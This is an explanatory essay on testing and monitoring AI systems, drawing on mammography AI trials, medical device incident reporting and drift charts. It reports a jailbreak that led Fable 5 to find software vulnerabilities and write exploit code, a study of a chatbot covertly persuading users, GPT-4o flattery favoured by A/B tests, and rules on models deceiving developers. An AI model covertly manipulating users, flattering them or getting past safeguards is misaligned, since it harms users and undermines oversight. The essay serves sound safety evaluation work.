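In the control group, two radiologists read every exam without AI. In the AI group, a program called Transpara first gave the exam a risk score from 1 to 10, and only exams that scored 10 went to two radiologists. These are the results for the first 39,996 women in the AI group:

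| AI score | Women | Radiologists per exam | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | One | 6 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | One | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 |
| No score (software failed) | 306 | Two | 0 |

The 7% of women with the top score of 10 had 85% of the cancers, and about one in 14 of these women had cancer. Radiologists could see the score, and Lång and colleagues wanted it to influence them. A radiologist who knows the risk at each score may look harder when the score is 10 and be slower to recall a healthy woman with a score of 2. A reader study would have had trouble testing these effects because it adds extra cancers to the cases being read.

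### A floor for stopping early

The team couldn't wait two years to learn whether a single reader was missing cancers, so it planned a safety check for when 80,000 women had joined. The check used the number of cancers found at screening, which the team could count within weeks. The screening programme normally found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women. If the rate in the AI group had fallen to 3 per 1,000, the team could have halted the trial.

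Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the control group. Radiologists did 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44.3% fewer than the 83,231 in the control group. The trial continued, and 105,934 women had joined by December 2022.

The floor was so low that a rate of 3.5 would have cleared it, even though radiologists would then have missed about 60 cancers in the AI group that two readers would normally have found. The floor therefore protected the women against little except a gross failure. The team also monitored the share of women whom radiologists called back for more tests, because a fall in that share could have been an earlier warning.

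MASAI largely avoided the false findings that can come from checking a trial's data repeatedly. The safety check did not include interval cancers and could end the trial early only for harm, not for success, so the team did not have to make the final test stricter.

A developer waiting for a slow outcome could do the same with a faster one, but it would have to publish the numerical floor before the release.

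### How the trial showed that AI was not much worse

The main result came in January 2026, nearly five years after the first woman joined the trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The ratio is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening allowed under the trial's criterion, was a ratio of 1.20. The whole interval lies below that margin, so the AI passed.

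We can reproduce the interval from the raw counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). There were 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women with AI, and 93 among 52,872 without. A count of n rare events typically varies by about √n through chance alone, so its relative error is about 1/√n. When we divide one count by another, we add the squares of their relative errors and take the square root. Statisticians work with the logarithm of the ratio, because the uncertainty is then roughly the same in both directions:

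standard error of ln(ratio) ≈ √(1/82 + 1/93) ≈ 0.151

The ratio is 0.879, and its natural logarithm is −0.129. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives −0.426 and 0.168, which convert back to ratios of 0.65 and 1.18. The precision depends almost entirely on the number of cancers, 175. The number of women matters mainly because a trial needs so many of them to observe that many cancers.

The same calculation shows what would have happened if the AI group had had a different number of interval cancers and the control group had still had 93:

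| Interval cancers with AI | Ratio | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 0.73 | 0.53 to 0.996 | AI is better |
| 82 (actual) | 0.88 | 0.65 to 1.18 | AI is not much worse |
| 84 | 0.90 | 0.67 to 1.21 | Inconclusive |
| 93 | 1.00 | 0.75 to 1.33 | Inconclusive |

Two more interval cancers among 53,043 women would have left the trial inconclusive. Equal interval cancer rates in the two groups would also have been inconclusive, because with so few cancers the upper limit of the confidence interval is about a third higher than the ratio of the rates. If AI-supported reading were exactly as good as two radiologists, a trial with this many cancers would pass less than a quarter of the time. Lång and colleagues had expected at least an 80% chance of passing with 100,000 women, which is hard to reconcile with these counts unless they expected AI to prevent more than a fifth of interval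 cancers. The result is still valid because the confidence interval already accounts for the small number of cancers, but luck may have helped the trial pass.

Many people read too much into the result. ecancer reported that AI reduces later cancer diagnoses by 12%, and the headline of *MASAI RCT* (2026), from Transpara's maker ScreenPoint Medical, announced a "12% reduction in interval cancer rate". The best estimate is a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from a third fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The registry entry separately required a significantly lower rate before AI could be called superior, which would have meant 68 or fewer interval cancers in the AI group. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, by an expert panel, correctly calls the fall nonsignificant. ScreenPoint Medical also advertised 27% fewer aggressive interval cancers, but this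 rests on 43 cases against 59, and the same arithmetic gives a confidence interval for the ratio of 0.49 to 1.08.

Sensitivity did differ significantly, at 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Sensitivity here is the share of cancers found at screening rather than later as interval cancers. Radiologists found 338 cancers at screening in the AI group and 262 in the control group, which also had 93 interval cancers. If the AI group had had the same number of interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 338 out of 431, or 78%. So most of the increase comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, few of which would have turned up as interval cancers within two years. Some of the women with these extra cancers probably benefited from earlier treatment, and others may have had treatment they never needed. The expert panel thought benefit more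 likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, none of the trial's three main analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis.

The 20% margin was a value judgement, though the team fixed it before seeing any results. The team would have tolerated about 35 more interval cancers for every 100,000 women screened in exchange for much less reading. A woman who bears the risk might choose a smaller margin than a hospital that is short of radiologists.

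A developer could compare a new model with its predecessor in the same way. It would have to show that the new model was no more than a stated amount worse, which is much harder than finding no significant difference. The interval in Active Site's trial of laboratory novices ran up to 2.62, far above a margin like 1.20. The developer should also compare every version with the same reference, because if each may be up to 20% worse than the last, five releases could multiply the rate of harm by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, without any of them failing.

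### What the design needs

MASAI could give a clear answer because it had:

- **A comparator.** The control group got the usual two readers, at the same clinics and in the same months.
- **A countable outcome.** A pathologist can confirm from a tissue sample whether a woman has breast cancer.
- **A registry that finds the outcome.** The regional cancer registry records a diagnosis even if the woman never returns to the clinic that screened her.
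- **Participants who do not affect one another.** The way a radiologist reads one woman's mammogram doesn't give another woman cancer.

Developers of frontier models can easily create a comparison group, but they have much more difficulty finding harms and preventing one participant's access from affecting other participants.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

One trial of a chatbot met most of these needs. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) investigated the fear that chatbots could quietly change their users' politics. They registered the design in advance and randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that secretly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second had an ordinary chatbot. The third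 had the ordinary chatbot and then one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy because they assigned people to openly persuasive conversations, which a chatbot can't force on its users.

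The conclusion is reasonable, and the trial is far better evidence than a test of how persuasive a model's arguments sound. Its outcome was also easier to measure than MASAI's, since researchers can ask people for their opinions. As with MASAI, the top of the interval matters as well as the estimate. If the three groups were equally large, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations either way. Adjusting for people's original views would narrow it. The covert effect could then be as large as 0.12, a third of the open one, which is small but not negligible.

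The covert chatbot also had to wait for the subject to come up. That is realistic, but a topic that people discuss with a chatbot every day, such as their health or marriage, might give it many more chances. It argued against each person's own view, so it pushed people in different directions. Someone trying to swing a referendum would push everybody in the same direction, and one percentage point can decide a close vote.

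The gap between open and covert persuasion may depend on when researchers measure it. In other experiments on open persuasion, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reported an effect of 12.9 percentage points straight after the conversation. When the researchers contacted the same people again in September 2026, the effect had shrunk to 1.9 points. If the 21-point effect shrank by the same proportion, about three points would remain. The covert effect might fade too, or it might last longer because it built up slowly. MASAI's registry entry fixed the time frame along with the outcome, and a persuasion trial needs to do the same, or a company could choose whichever date suited it.

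### What companies measure in A/B tests

AI companies already run randomised experiments on their own users. In an A/B test, a random share of users gets a new version while the rest keep the old one. *Expanding on sycophancy* describes OpenAI running such tests with a small number of users after a model had passed its safety checks. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how they used the product.

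A/B tests have a proper comparator, but they usually measure whether people like the product. Four OpenAI employees told the New York Times, in a report reprinted by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that one version of GPT-4o stood out in April 2025 because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's update that month became notorious for flattering people. The blog post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that a company that keeps choosing versions this way will end up optimising for retention, whether or not anyone intends it. This seems right, because choosing the version people return to most often also selects whatever habits of the model bring them back, including bad ones.

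A company with many millions of users could run a more precise test than MASAI. Suppose it gave each of two versions to a million people and could count a harm as common as interval cancers were in MASAI's control group. Each group would have about 1,760 cases. If the two rates were equal, the confidence interval for their ratio would run from about 0.94 to 1.07, so the company could rule out an increase of more than 7%, whereas MASAI could barely rule out an increase of 20%.

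But the company would have to find the cases. Someone who follows bad medical advice may never tell the chatbot what happened, and no registry links chatbot accounts to hospital records. People who come to harm may also stop using the product and so disappear from the usage data, whereas a woman who stopped going to screening could still appear in the Swedish registry.

Surveys could fill part of the gap. OpenAI and researchers at MIT ran a month-long study of 981 people on how ChatGPT affected their emotional well-being, according to the MIT Media Lab's copy of the New York Times report. A company could ask similar questions of a random sample of users in both halves of an A/B test. It would first publish how much worse the answers could get before it cancelled the update. It could also tell people about the experiment and let them opt out, as the Swedish clinics did. If only 0.2% refused,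 the company would still have almost its full sample.

### When one person's access affects someone else

Even a perfect count of harms can mislead if giving the model to one person changes what happens to another. Statisticians call this interference. Suppose a company gives a new model to a random half of two million people, and fraudsters in that half use it to write more convincing messages, which they send to people whichever half they are in. Victims rise from 1,000 to 1,300 a year in each half. The ratio between the halves is 1.00, with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.08. The model would easily pass MASAI's margin even though it led to 600 more victims a year.

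Interference can also exaggerate a benefit. If people with the model write better job applications, they may get jobs that would otherwise have gone to people without it. The trial would show a large gain for users, most of which would disappear once everybody had the model.

MASAI was open to mild interference between its two groups, because the same 16 radiologists read exams in both. If months of relying on AI had weakened their skills, readings in the control group would have been worse too, and the comparison would have understated the harm. Anything that makes the groups more alike makes it harder to show that a product is better and easier to show that it is not much worse, so interference is especially dangerous in a trial meant to show that a release does no harm.

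Researchers can reduce interference by randomising whole groups of people (clusters). The University of Oxford's *AgeX* describes cluster-randomised trials in England that tested offering breast screening to a wider range of ages and randomised 4.5 million women from 2009 to 2020. A developer could give a model to everyone at some companies and to nobody at others, so colleagues who share code and documents are in the same group.

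A stepped-wedge trial randomises the order in which clusters get a product that all of them will eventually have. Sánchez mentions a trial of AI in four stroke centres that used this design. It would suit a staged release because the organisations still waiting form the comparison group. When Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to join Glasswing, it could have admitted a random half a month before the rest and compared how many serious flaws each half fixed. The delay would have left some flaws open for longer, but randomising the order has very little downside if a developer can't set everyone up at once anyway.

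Clusters provide less information per person, because people in the same organisation tend to resemble one another. With m people in each cluster, the variance of the result grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of people in the same cluster. For 100 companies with 1,000 employees each, and a ρ of only 0.02, the factor is about 21. The trial's 100,000 employees would provide about as much information as 4,800 people randomised one by one.

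Randomising clusters also helps only with effects that stay inside them. An attacker at one company can break into another, and a false story from one region can spread across the country within hours. Larger clusters contain more of the damage, but there are fewer of them to compare, and a dangerous virus could reach every region in the trial. Harms like that would leave no unaffected group to compare against, so a developer has to run its experiments on earlier steps, such as what a novice can do in a laboratory with the model's help.

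## Monitoring after release: incident reports, drift and withdrawal

After a trial ends, people use the product in new places and with new equipment. Post-market surveillance means collecting and acting on safety and performance data once a product is on sale. The data can come from people who notice problems or from the product itself, and the strongest response is to withdraw the product. Medicine has legal duties to report problems and a public database of reports, though both suit AI poorly. AI companies have much better records of what their products did, but they usually don't know what happened afterwards.

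### Reporting before anyone knows the cause

An adverse event is any unwanted occurrence during or after use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the American rules for reporting these events. A manufacturer must tell the FDA about any death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, and about any malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. It usually has 30 days to report, but only five working days if it has to act to protect the public from substantial harm. Importers and hospitals also have reporting duties, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

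The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), which *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* describes as a collection of suspected device-related events. The FDA asks for reports of suspected events because the person reporting rarely knows the cause. If hospitals had to prove the cause first, a hospital with one unexplained case might not report it, and nobody would notice that ten hospitals had the same problem.

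Incident reporting also produces many false leads. Babic and colleagues found two deaths among the reports on AI devices, both of people who used a blood glucose meter from DarioHealth. In both cases the family had told the company that the death was unrelated to the meter or gave no sign that it was involved. Babic and colleagues want an independent investigation of every serious injury or death before anyone files a report. That would reduce the false leads in the database but delay the reports. Investigating afterwards and adding the result to the report would avoid the delay.

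### Finding a signal in the reports

Suppose MAUDE holds 1,000 reports about software that prioritizes chest X-rays, and 40 of them concern the hypothetical lung cancer tool. An analyst wants to know whether late diagnoses are unusually common among those 40.

| | Late diagnosis | Any other problem |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer tool | 12 | 28 |
| All other tools | 60 | 900 |

The reporting odds ratio compares the two rows:

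(12/28) ÷ (60/900) ≈ 6.4

The standard error of the odds ratio's logarithm is √(1/12 + 1/28 + 1/60 + 1/900), or about 0.37, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 3.1 to 13.3. Analysts often count a result as a signal if the lower limit is above 1 and there are at least three reports. A signal is a reason to read the reports and investigate, but it doesn't establish that the tool caused the incidents.

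The ratio works even if people report very few problems, as long as they underreport every kind at the same rate. If hospitals reported only one in ten of every problem with every tool, all four numbers would fall to a tenth and the ratio would stay the same. Uneven reporting can distort the ratio. A newspaper story about one late diagnosis could prompt hospitals to report a dozen old ones. A hundred reports about failed logins would turn the 28 into 128, and the ratio would fall to 1.4, with an interval that includes 1.

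The ratio also doesn't measure how risky the tool is, because MAUDE doesn't record how often anyone uses a device. Twelve late diagnoses in a million X-rays would be a much lower rate than 12 in 10,000.

### What the reports on AI devices contain

Babic and colleagues examined 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023 for a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, DarioHealth's meter and a laboratory system that identifies microbes, accounted for 594 of the reports. These products may not be worse than the others, since their makers may be more diligent about reporting.

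None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 32% had no date, compared with 22% for devices in general. Location matters for imaging AI because a system can work well at one hospital and badly at another.

At the other extreme, Babic and colleagues' table lists only two reports for the product code that covers stroke-alert software like Viz.ai's. It is hard to believe that the more than 30 products with this code, running in so many hospitals, went wrong only twice.

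A missed tumour seldom looks like a device fault. The software flags nothing, the patient goes home, and the cancer is found months later, perhaps at another hospital. Even then, the software may have worked as its maker promised. The lung cancer tool is now in 40 hospitals whose patients have 6,000 lung cancers a year. When working normally, it misses about 18% of them, or 1,080. If a fault cut its sensitivity from 82% to 77%, it would miss another 300, and no doctor looking at one of the 1,380 cases could tell whether the fault had caused the miss.

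Babic and colleagues make the same point about probabilities. If a program gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, that isn't a malfunction, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its probabilities are badly wrong. Only someone with all 100 results can see this, and the reporting system works one patient at a time. People also don't file reports when doctors find a program useless and start to ignore it.

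MAUDE reports also include human mistakes. In one case, HeartFlow's heart-scan analysis gave a negative result for a patient who later developed serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. The company traced the error to one of its analysts, not the software. MAUDE lists the event as an injury, which is reasonable if the product is the whole service, but including such cases makes the database a poor guide to the AI's performance.

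Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43. Only 14 of those had a report in MAUDE, the FDA's adverse event database, and 22 had neither a MAUDE report nor a safety notice on the websites of 18 European regulators. Devices with a MAUDE report were recalled more often than the rest (27% against 3.4%), but some of those reports may have followed the recall, so MAUDE is probably less useful as an early warning than these figures suggest.

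### Duties to report AI incidents

No regulator runs a public equivalent of MAUDE for frontier models, and researchers have paid less attention to monitoring after release than to testing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) covers risk management from planning to mitigation, but leaves out monitoring and reporting to keep the project manageable.

Two sets of rules from 2025 require developers to report incidents. The European Union's AI Act covers serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how its signatories will report them. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has its own list of "critical safety incidents".

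| | FDA device rules | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Manufacturers, importers, hospitals | Developers that signed | Frontier developers |
| What they report | Deaths, serious injuries, dangerous malfunctions | Deaths, serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, serious security breaches | Deaths or injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
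| Deadline | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Who sees the report | The public | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services |

The European list is much broader. If someone died after following a chatbot's medical advice, a signatory that suspected a causal link would have ten days to report the death. California's law would normally not cover the same death, because it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A weakness of both sets of rules is that the developer must first find out about the harm. By contrast, an American hospital must report a patient's death that a medical device may have caused, even if the manufacturer doesn't know about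 it.

The FDA's reporting rules also cover malfunctions that hurt nobody but could cause serious harm if they happened again. SB 53 comes close in one case, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Neither SB 53 nor the European code appears to cover a newly discovered jailbreak that nobody has yet used to do harm. A rule for reporting such near misses would be easy to write and would produce information early enough to be useful.

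Confidentiality is the other big difference. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law and provides only for an anonymised annual summary. There are good reasons for this, since a detailed account of a jailbreak could help others repeat it. But outside researchers discovered how poor MAUDE's reports on AI are, and they could do so because anyone can download them. With frontier models, only the authorities could calculate a reporting odds ratio or notice that half the entries had no date.

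### Drift and the wait for the right answer

Monitoring performance directly doesn't depend on anyone filing a report. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. They distinguish three ways in which the world can drift away from the data that developers used:

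- **Covariate shift.** The inputs change. The hospital buys a new X-ray machine, and its images look slightly different.
- **Label shift.** The disease becomes more or less common, as flu does with the seasons.
- **Concept drift.** The same input comes to have a different correct answer. New guidelines might tell doctors to treat as cancer a kind of growth that they used to leave alone.

A hospital can look for the first kind of drift without knowing who has cancer, because it needs only the images or the software's output. The hospitals using the lung cancer tool track the share of X-rays that it flags. Suppose each of the 40 hospitals tests once a week, at the usual 5% significance level, whether this share has changed. Even if nothing is wrong, they will get about 104 false alarms a year in total, and staff will soon stop investigating.

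Dolin and colleagues want monitoring that controls the rate of false alarms. Among the methods they mention is the CUSUM chart, which keeps a running score. Suppose the tool normally flags 18% of X-rays and a hospital wants to detect a rise to 24%. The score starts at 1, and each new X-ray multiplies it by how much likelier that result would be at the higher rate:

flagged: 0.24 / 0.18 ≈ 1.33

not flagged: 0.76 / 0.82 ≈ 0.93

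Whenever the score drops below 1, the hospital puts it back to 1, so that a long run of good results can't hide a new problem. It investigates when the score reaches a limit. With a limit of 10,000 and 25,000 X-rays a year, each hospital would have a false alarm about once in 40 years, so there would be about one a year across all 40. The chart would still detect a true rate of 24% after roughly 800 X-rays, or 12 days. It would detect a jump to 31%, like the one after the new X-ray machine arrived, in less than four. (This assumes that one X-ray tells us nothing about the next. A flu outbreak would set the chart off, though a hospital might want to know about that too.)

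The flagging rate can stay at 18% while the tool flags the wrong patients. To catch that, Dolin and colleagues would test whether accuracy has fallen by more than a tolerance chosen in advance, much like a non-inferiority margin. This test requires confirmed diagnoses. Each of the 40 hospitals sees about 150 of these cancers a year. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 82% to 72% with reasonable certainty would take about 100 cancers, which one hospital would see in eight months, and the cancer registry might need another year to supply the diagnoses. By then the fault could be nearly two years old. Pooling the hospitals would collect the 100 cancers in a week, but data from the other 39 would dilute the effect of a fault at one hospital.

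Most radiologists are far from using charts like these. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe in the spring of 2024 for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*. Most of the radiologists' AI projects weren't yet in full clinical use. They most often monitored the AI by manually reviewing old cases and comparing its output with the radiologist's report. Few used automated or statistical methods. The interviewees complained of too little time and money, colleagues who didn't record the AI's mistakes, and vendors who couldn't explain how to monitor their own product.

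The true situation is probably worse, because Chow and colleagues heard from the departments most likely to be checking their AI. They invited people with an interest in radiology AI, and fewer than half agreed to take part. In a 2022 survey that they cite, 58% of 185 respondents weren't comparing the AI's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis.

Judging the software against the radiologist's report also leaves out cancers that both the radiologist and the software missed, which makes the software look more sensitive than it is. This happened with the lung cancer tool during its shadow deployment.

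The FDA has begun to ask manufacturers for more monitoring after release. In draft guidance in 2025, it said they should have a plan to track performance, according to *From Bench to Bedside*. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* reports that later that year the agency asked the public how to measure drift and what should trigger a closer look. Both steps suggest that the agency hasn't yet settled on a method to require.

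### What AI companies can see in their logs

A developer that runs a model on its own computers has information that MAUDE lacks: how many conversations took place, which version of the model answered, and what the user and the model wrote. The developer could run a CUSUM chart on the share of requests that its classifiers block and detect a change within hours.

A successful jailbreak is like a missed tumour, because the classifier doesn't detect it and the share of blocked requests stays the same. A company that learns of a new technique can search stored conversations for earlier uses of it. This is one purpose of Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Mythos-class models, which also covers traffic through other companies' cloud services. Stored conversations can also reveal attacks spread across many requests that each look harmless.

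Business customers may object to having confidential data kept, and Anthropic has accepted limits in return for keeping it. It won't use the data to train models or for anything unrelated to safety, it logs every time an employee looks at it, and it deletes nearly all of it after 30 days. OpenAI has also usually kept API logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but it has let approved customers opt out. Such an exemption is a serious gap for a dangerous model, because a careful attacker would try to look like an approved customer.

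If conversations are kept for thirty days, there is enough time to study a jailbreak, but many of its consequences will surface later. A company may not discover for months that someone has broken into its network, and by then the conversation in which the intruder planned the attack has probably been deleted. In MASAI, the cancer registry tracked outcomes over about two years. Keeping every conversation that long would expose a lot of private material to theft or misuse. A reasonable compromise might be to delete most conversations on schedule, but keep those that a classifier flagged or that relate to a reported incident.

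Even if the developer stored conversations for longer, it would not know what happened outside them. It can see that a model told someone with a sudden, severe headache to lie down in a dark room, but not whether that person reached a hospital. When a user asks for help with a program, the developer often cannot see where the program ran.

### How device recalls work

In the United States, a device recall can be a correction made without sending the device back, such as a software update or a warning to users. Manufacturers usually start recalls, and the FDA sorts them into three classes by danger. Class I is for defects with a reasonable chance of causing death or serious harm.

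*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices had had at least one recall by November 2024. Those 60 devices had 182 recalls in total, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. Manufacturers began 79 of the recalls (43%) within a year of the device's clearance, about double the share for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. One reason may be that so many AI devices are new, since a device cleared in 2023 can't yet have had a recall in its fifth year.

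Recalls take far longer to close than to start. When Lee and colleagues' study ended, 108 of the 182 recalls were still open, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years.

Lee and colleagues also found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. In Ren and colleagues' raw figures, 7.8% of devices without a clinical study had a recall, compared with 2.6% of devices with one, but the evidence became much weaker when they allowed for other differences. Hardware mattered more, with recalls for 12.1% of products that included it and 2.1% of standalone software. Many of the recalls of "AI devices" may therefore have had little to do with the AI, and it would be unwise to use them to estimate how often imaging software fails.

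### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic had to suspend access to its newest product three days after releasing it. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it received an order on 12 June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

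Anthropic's statement refers only to "the US government". *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. It calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later rescinded the order.

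| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposed export controls, and Anthropic switched off both models |
| 26 June | The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifted the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 became available again worldwide |

The controls lasted 18 days, though press accounts ranged from two weeks (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*) to about three (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

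Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their technique led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks, some less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique did not give access to any of the abilities that made Mythos special.

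If that is correct, the order was an overreaction. But the government's side is largely missing. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that it had received only verbal evidence, so most of what we know about the cause comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product restored. Anyone with Amazon's prompts could at least check the comparison with other models.

Export controls were also an odd choice for the purpose. If Fable 5 really had become a dangerous hacking tool, an American criminal could have misused it as easily as a foreign one. The order stopped both only because Anthropic couldn't tell American users from foreign ones.

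It did show that the government had more power than the voluntary review in an executive order ten days earlier suggested. The Commerce Department took a model away from hundreds of millions of people in one evening. Sobhan reported that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Anthropic objected to the process. It said that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It also said that a general rule of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop all new releases.

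Temporarily withdrawing a product during an investigation can be sensible, especially when the danger might be severe and the evidence is unclear. But the order should have stated the defect and what the company had to do to get the product back on the market.

### What the repair proved

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". The company admitted that the new classifier would also block more harmless requests during ordinary coding (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*), just as lowering the threshold on a mammogram program produces more false alarms.

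The 99% figure applies to the technique the classifier was built to stop. A convincing test of Anthropic's repair would use jailbreaks that its engineers had never seen, just as the retrained lung cancer tool needed a test at a new hospital. The company invited outsiders to look for such jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

The dispute arose partly because nobody had agreed how bad a jailbreak has to be before a company or government should act. Anthropic has since published a draft scale, which it began developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Like the FDA's recall classes, it is meant to match the response to the danger. It has four criteria:

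- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone else could find it

Amazon's technique scores low on the first two criteria if Anthropic's tests are right. It might score high on the third, since Anthropic described the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Its score on the fourth presumably rose once the story was in the news. The overall result depends on how the scores are combined, and the first criterion surely has to outweigh the others, because a jailbreak that provides nothing new is harmless even if anyone can find and use it.

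The scale would be more useful if each level came with a deadline and a required action, as an urgent device report does. Anthropic has promised to start work immediately on the most severe jailbreaks and to quickly tell the government about significant ones. Both commitments are voluntary, and the second has no specific deadline.

### Matching conversations to consequences

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 worldwide faster than any hospital supplier could collect a faulty device or get every customer to install an update. The developer controls the only copy, so no old versions remain in use. This is an advantage over medicine, but the developer has to know when to withdraw a model. In this case outside researchers raised the warning, just as the FDA relies on people outside the manufacturer to notice what the manufacturer has missed.

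Medicine's most valuable advantage is its ability to connect a product to what later happened to patients, as MASAI did through the Swedish cancer registry. For drugs, the FDA's Sentinel system searches health data for signs of harm instead of waiting for reports. Hillis and colleagues point out that this kind of evidence has led to drugs being withdrawn, and that nobody collects it systematically for radiology AI. Device regulators could build a similar system from existing records.

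AI companies would find it much harder to link a harm to the use of their model. The victim of a cyberattack doesn't know which model the attacker used, if any, and nothing in the victim's incident report links it to the attacker's account. Investigators could sometimes make this link by comparing code found on the victim's computers with code in the developer's logs. This would only work if victims had a duty to report serious attacks, developers had a duty to search their logs when asked, and the logs still existed by then. To study harm to users themselves, a company could ask them for permission to match their accounts with their medical records, though those who agreed might not be typical.

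None of this would work for a model with downloadable weights, because its developer has no logs of what people do with their copies.

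## How much testing it takes to rule out a rare harm

Developers learn of a harm from logs and incident reports only after somebody has suffered it. Before release, they have only their tests, and for the worst harms they hope to see no failures. A test record with no failures is more reassuring when it covers more trials.

### The rule of three

Suppose each use of a product has the same chance p of causing a certain harm, and no use affects another. The chance that n uses all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't reject is the one for which

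(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 tests produce no harm, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests can't rule out a rate that would cause about 1,000 harms in a million uses.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the rate | Harms that bound allows in a million uses | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 harm at least once |
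|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 33 | 30,000 | 1% |
| 1,500 | 1 in 500 | 2,000 | 14% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 26% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 95% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | Almost 100% |

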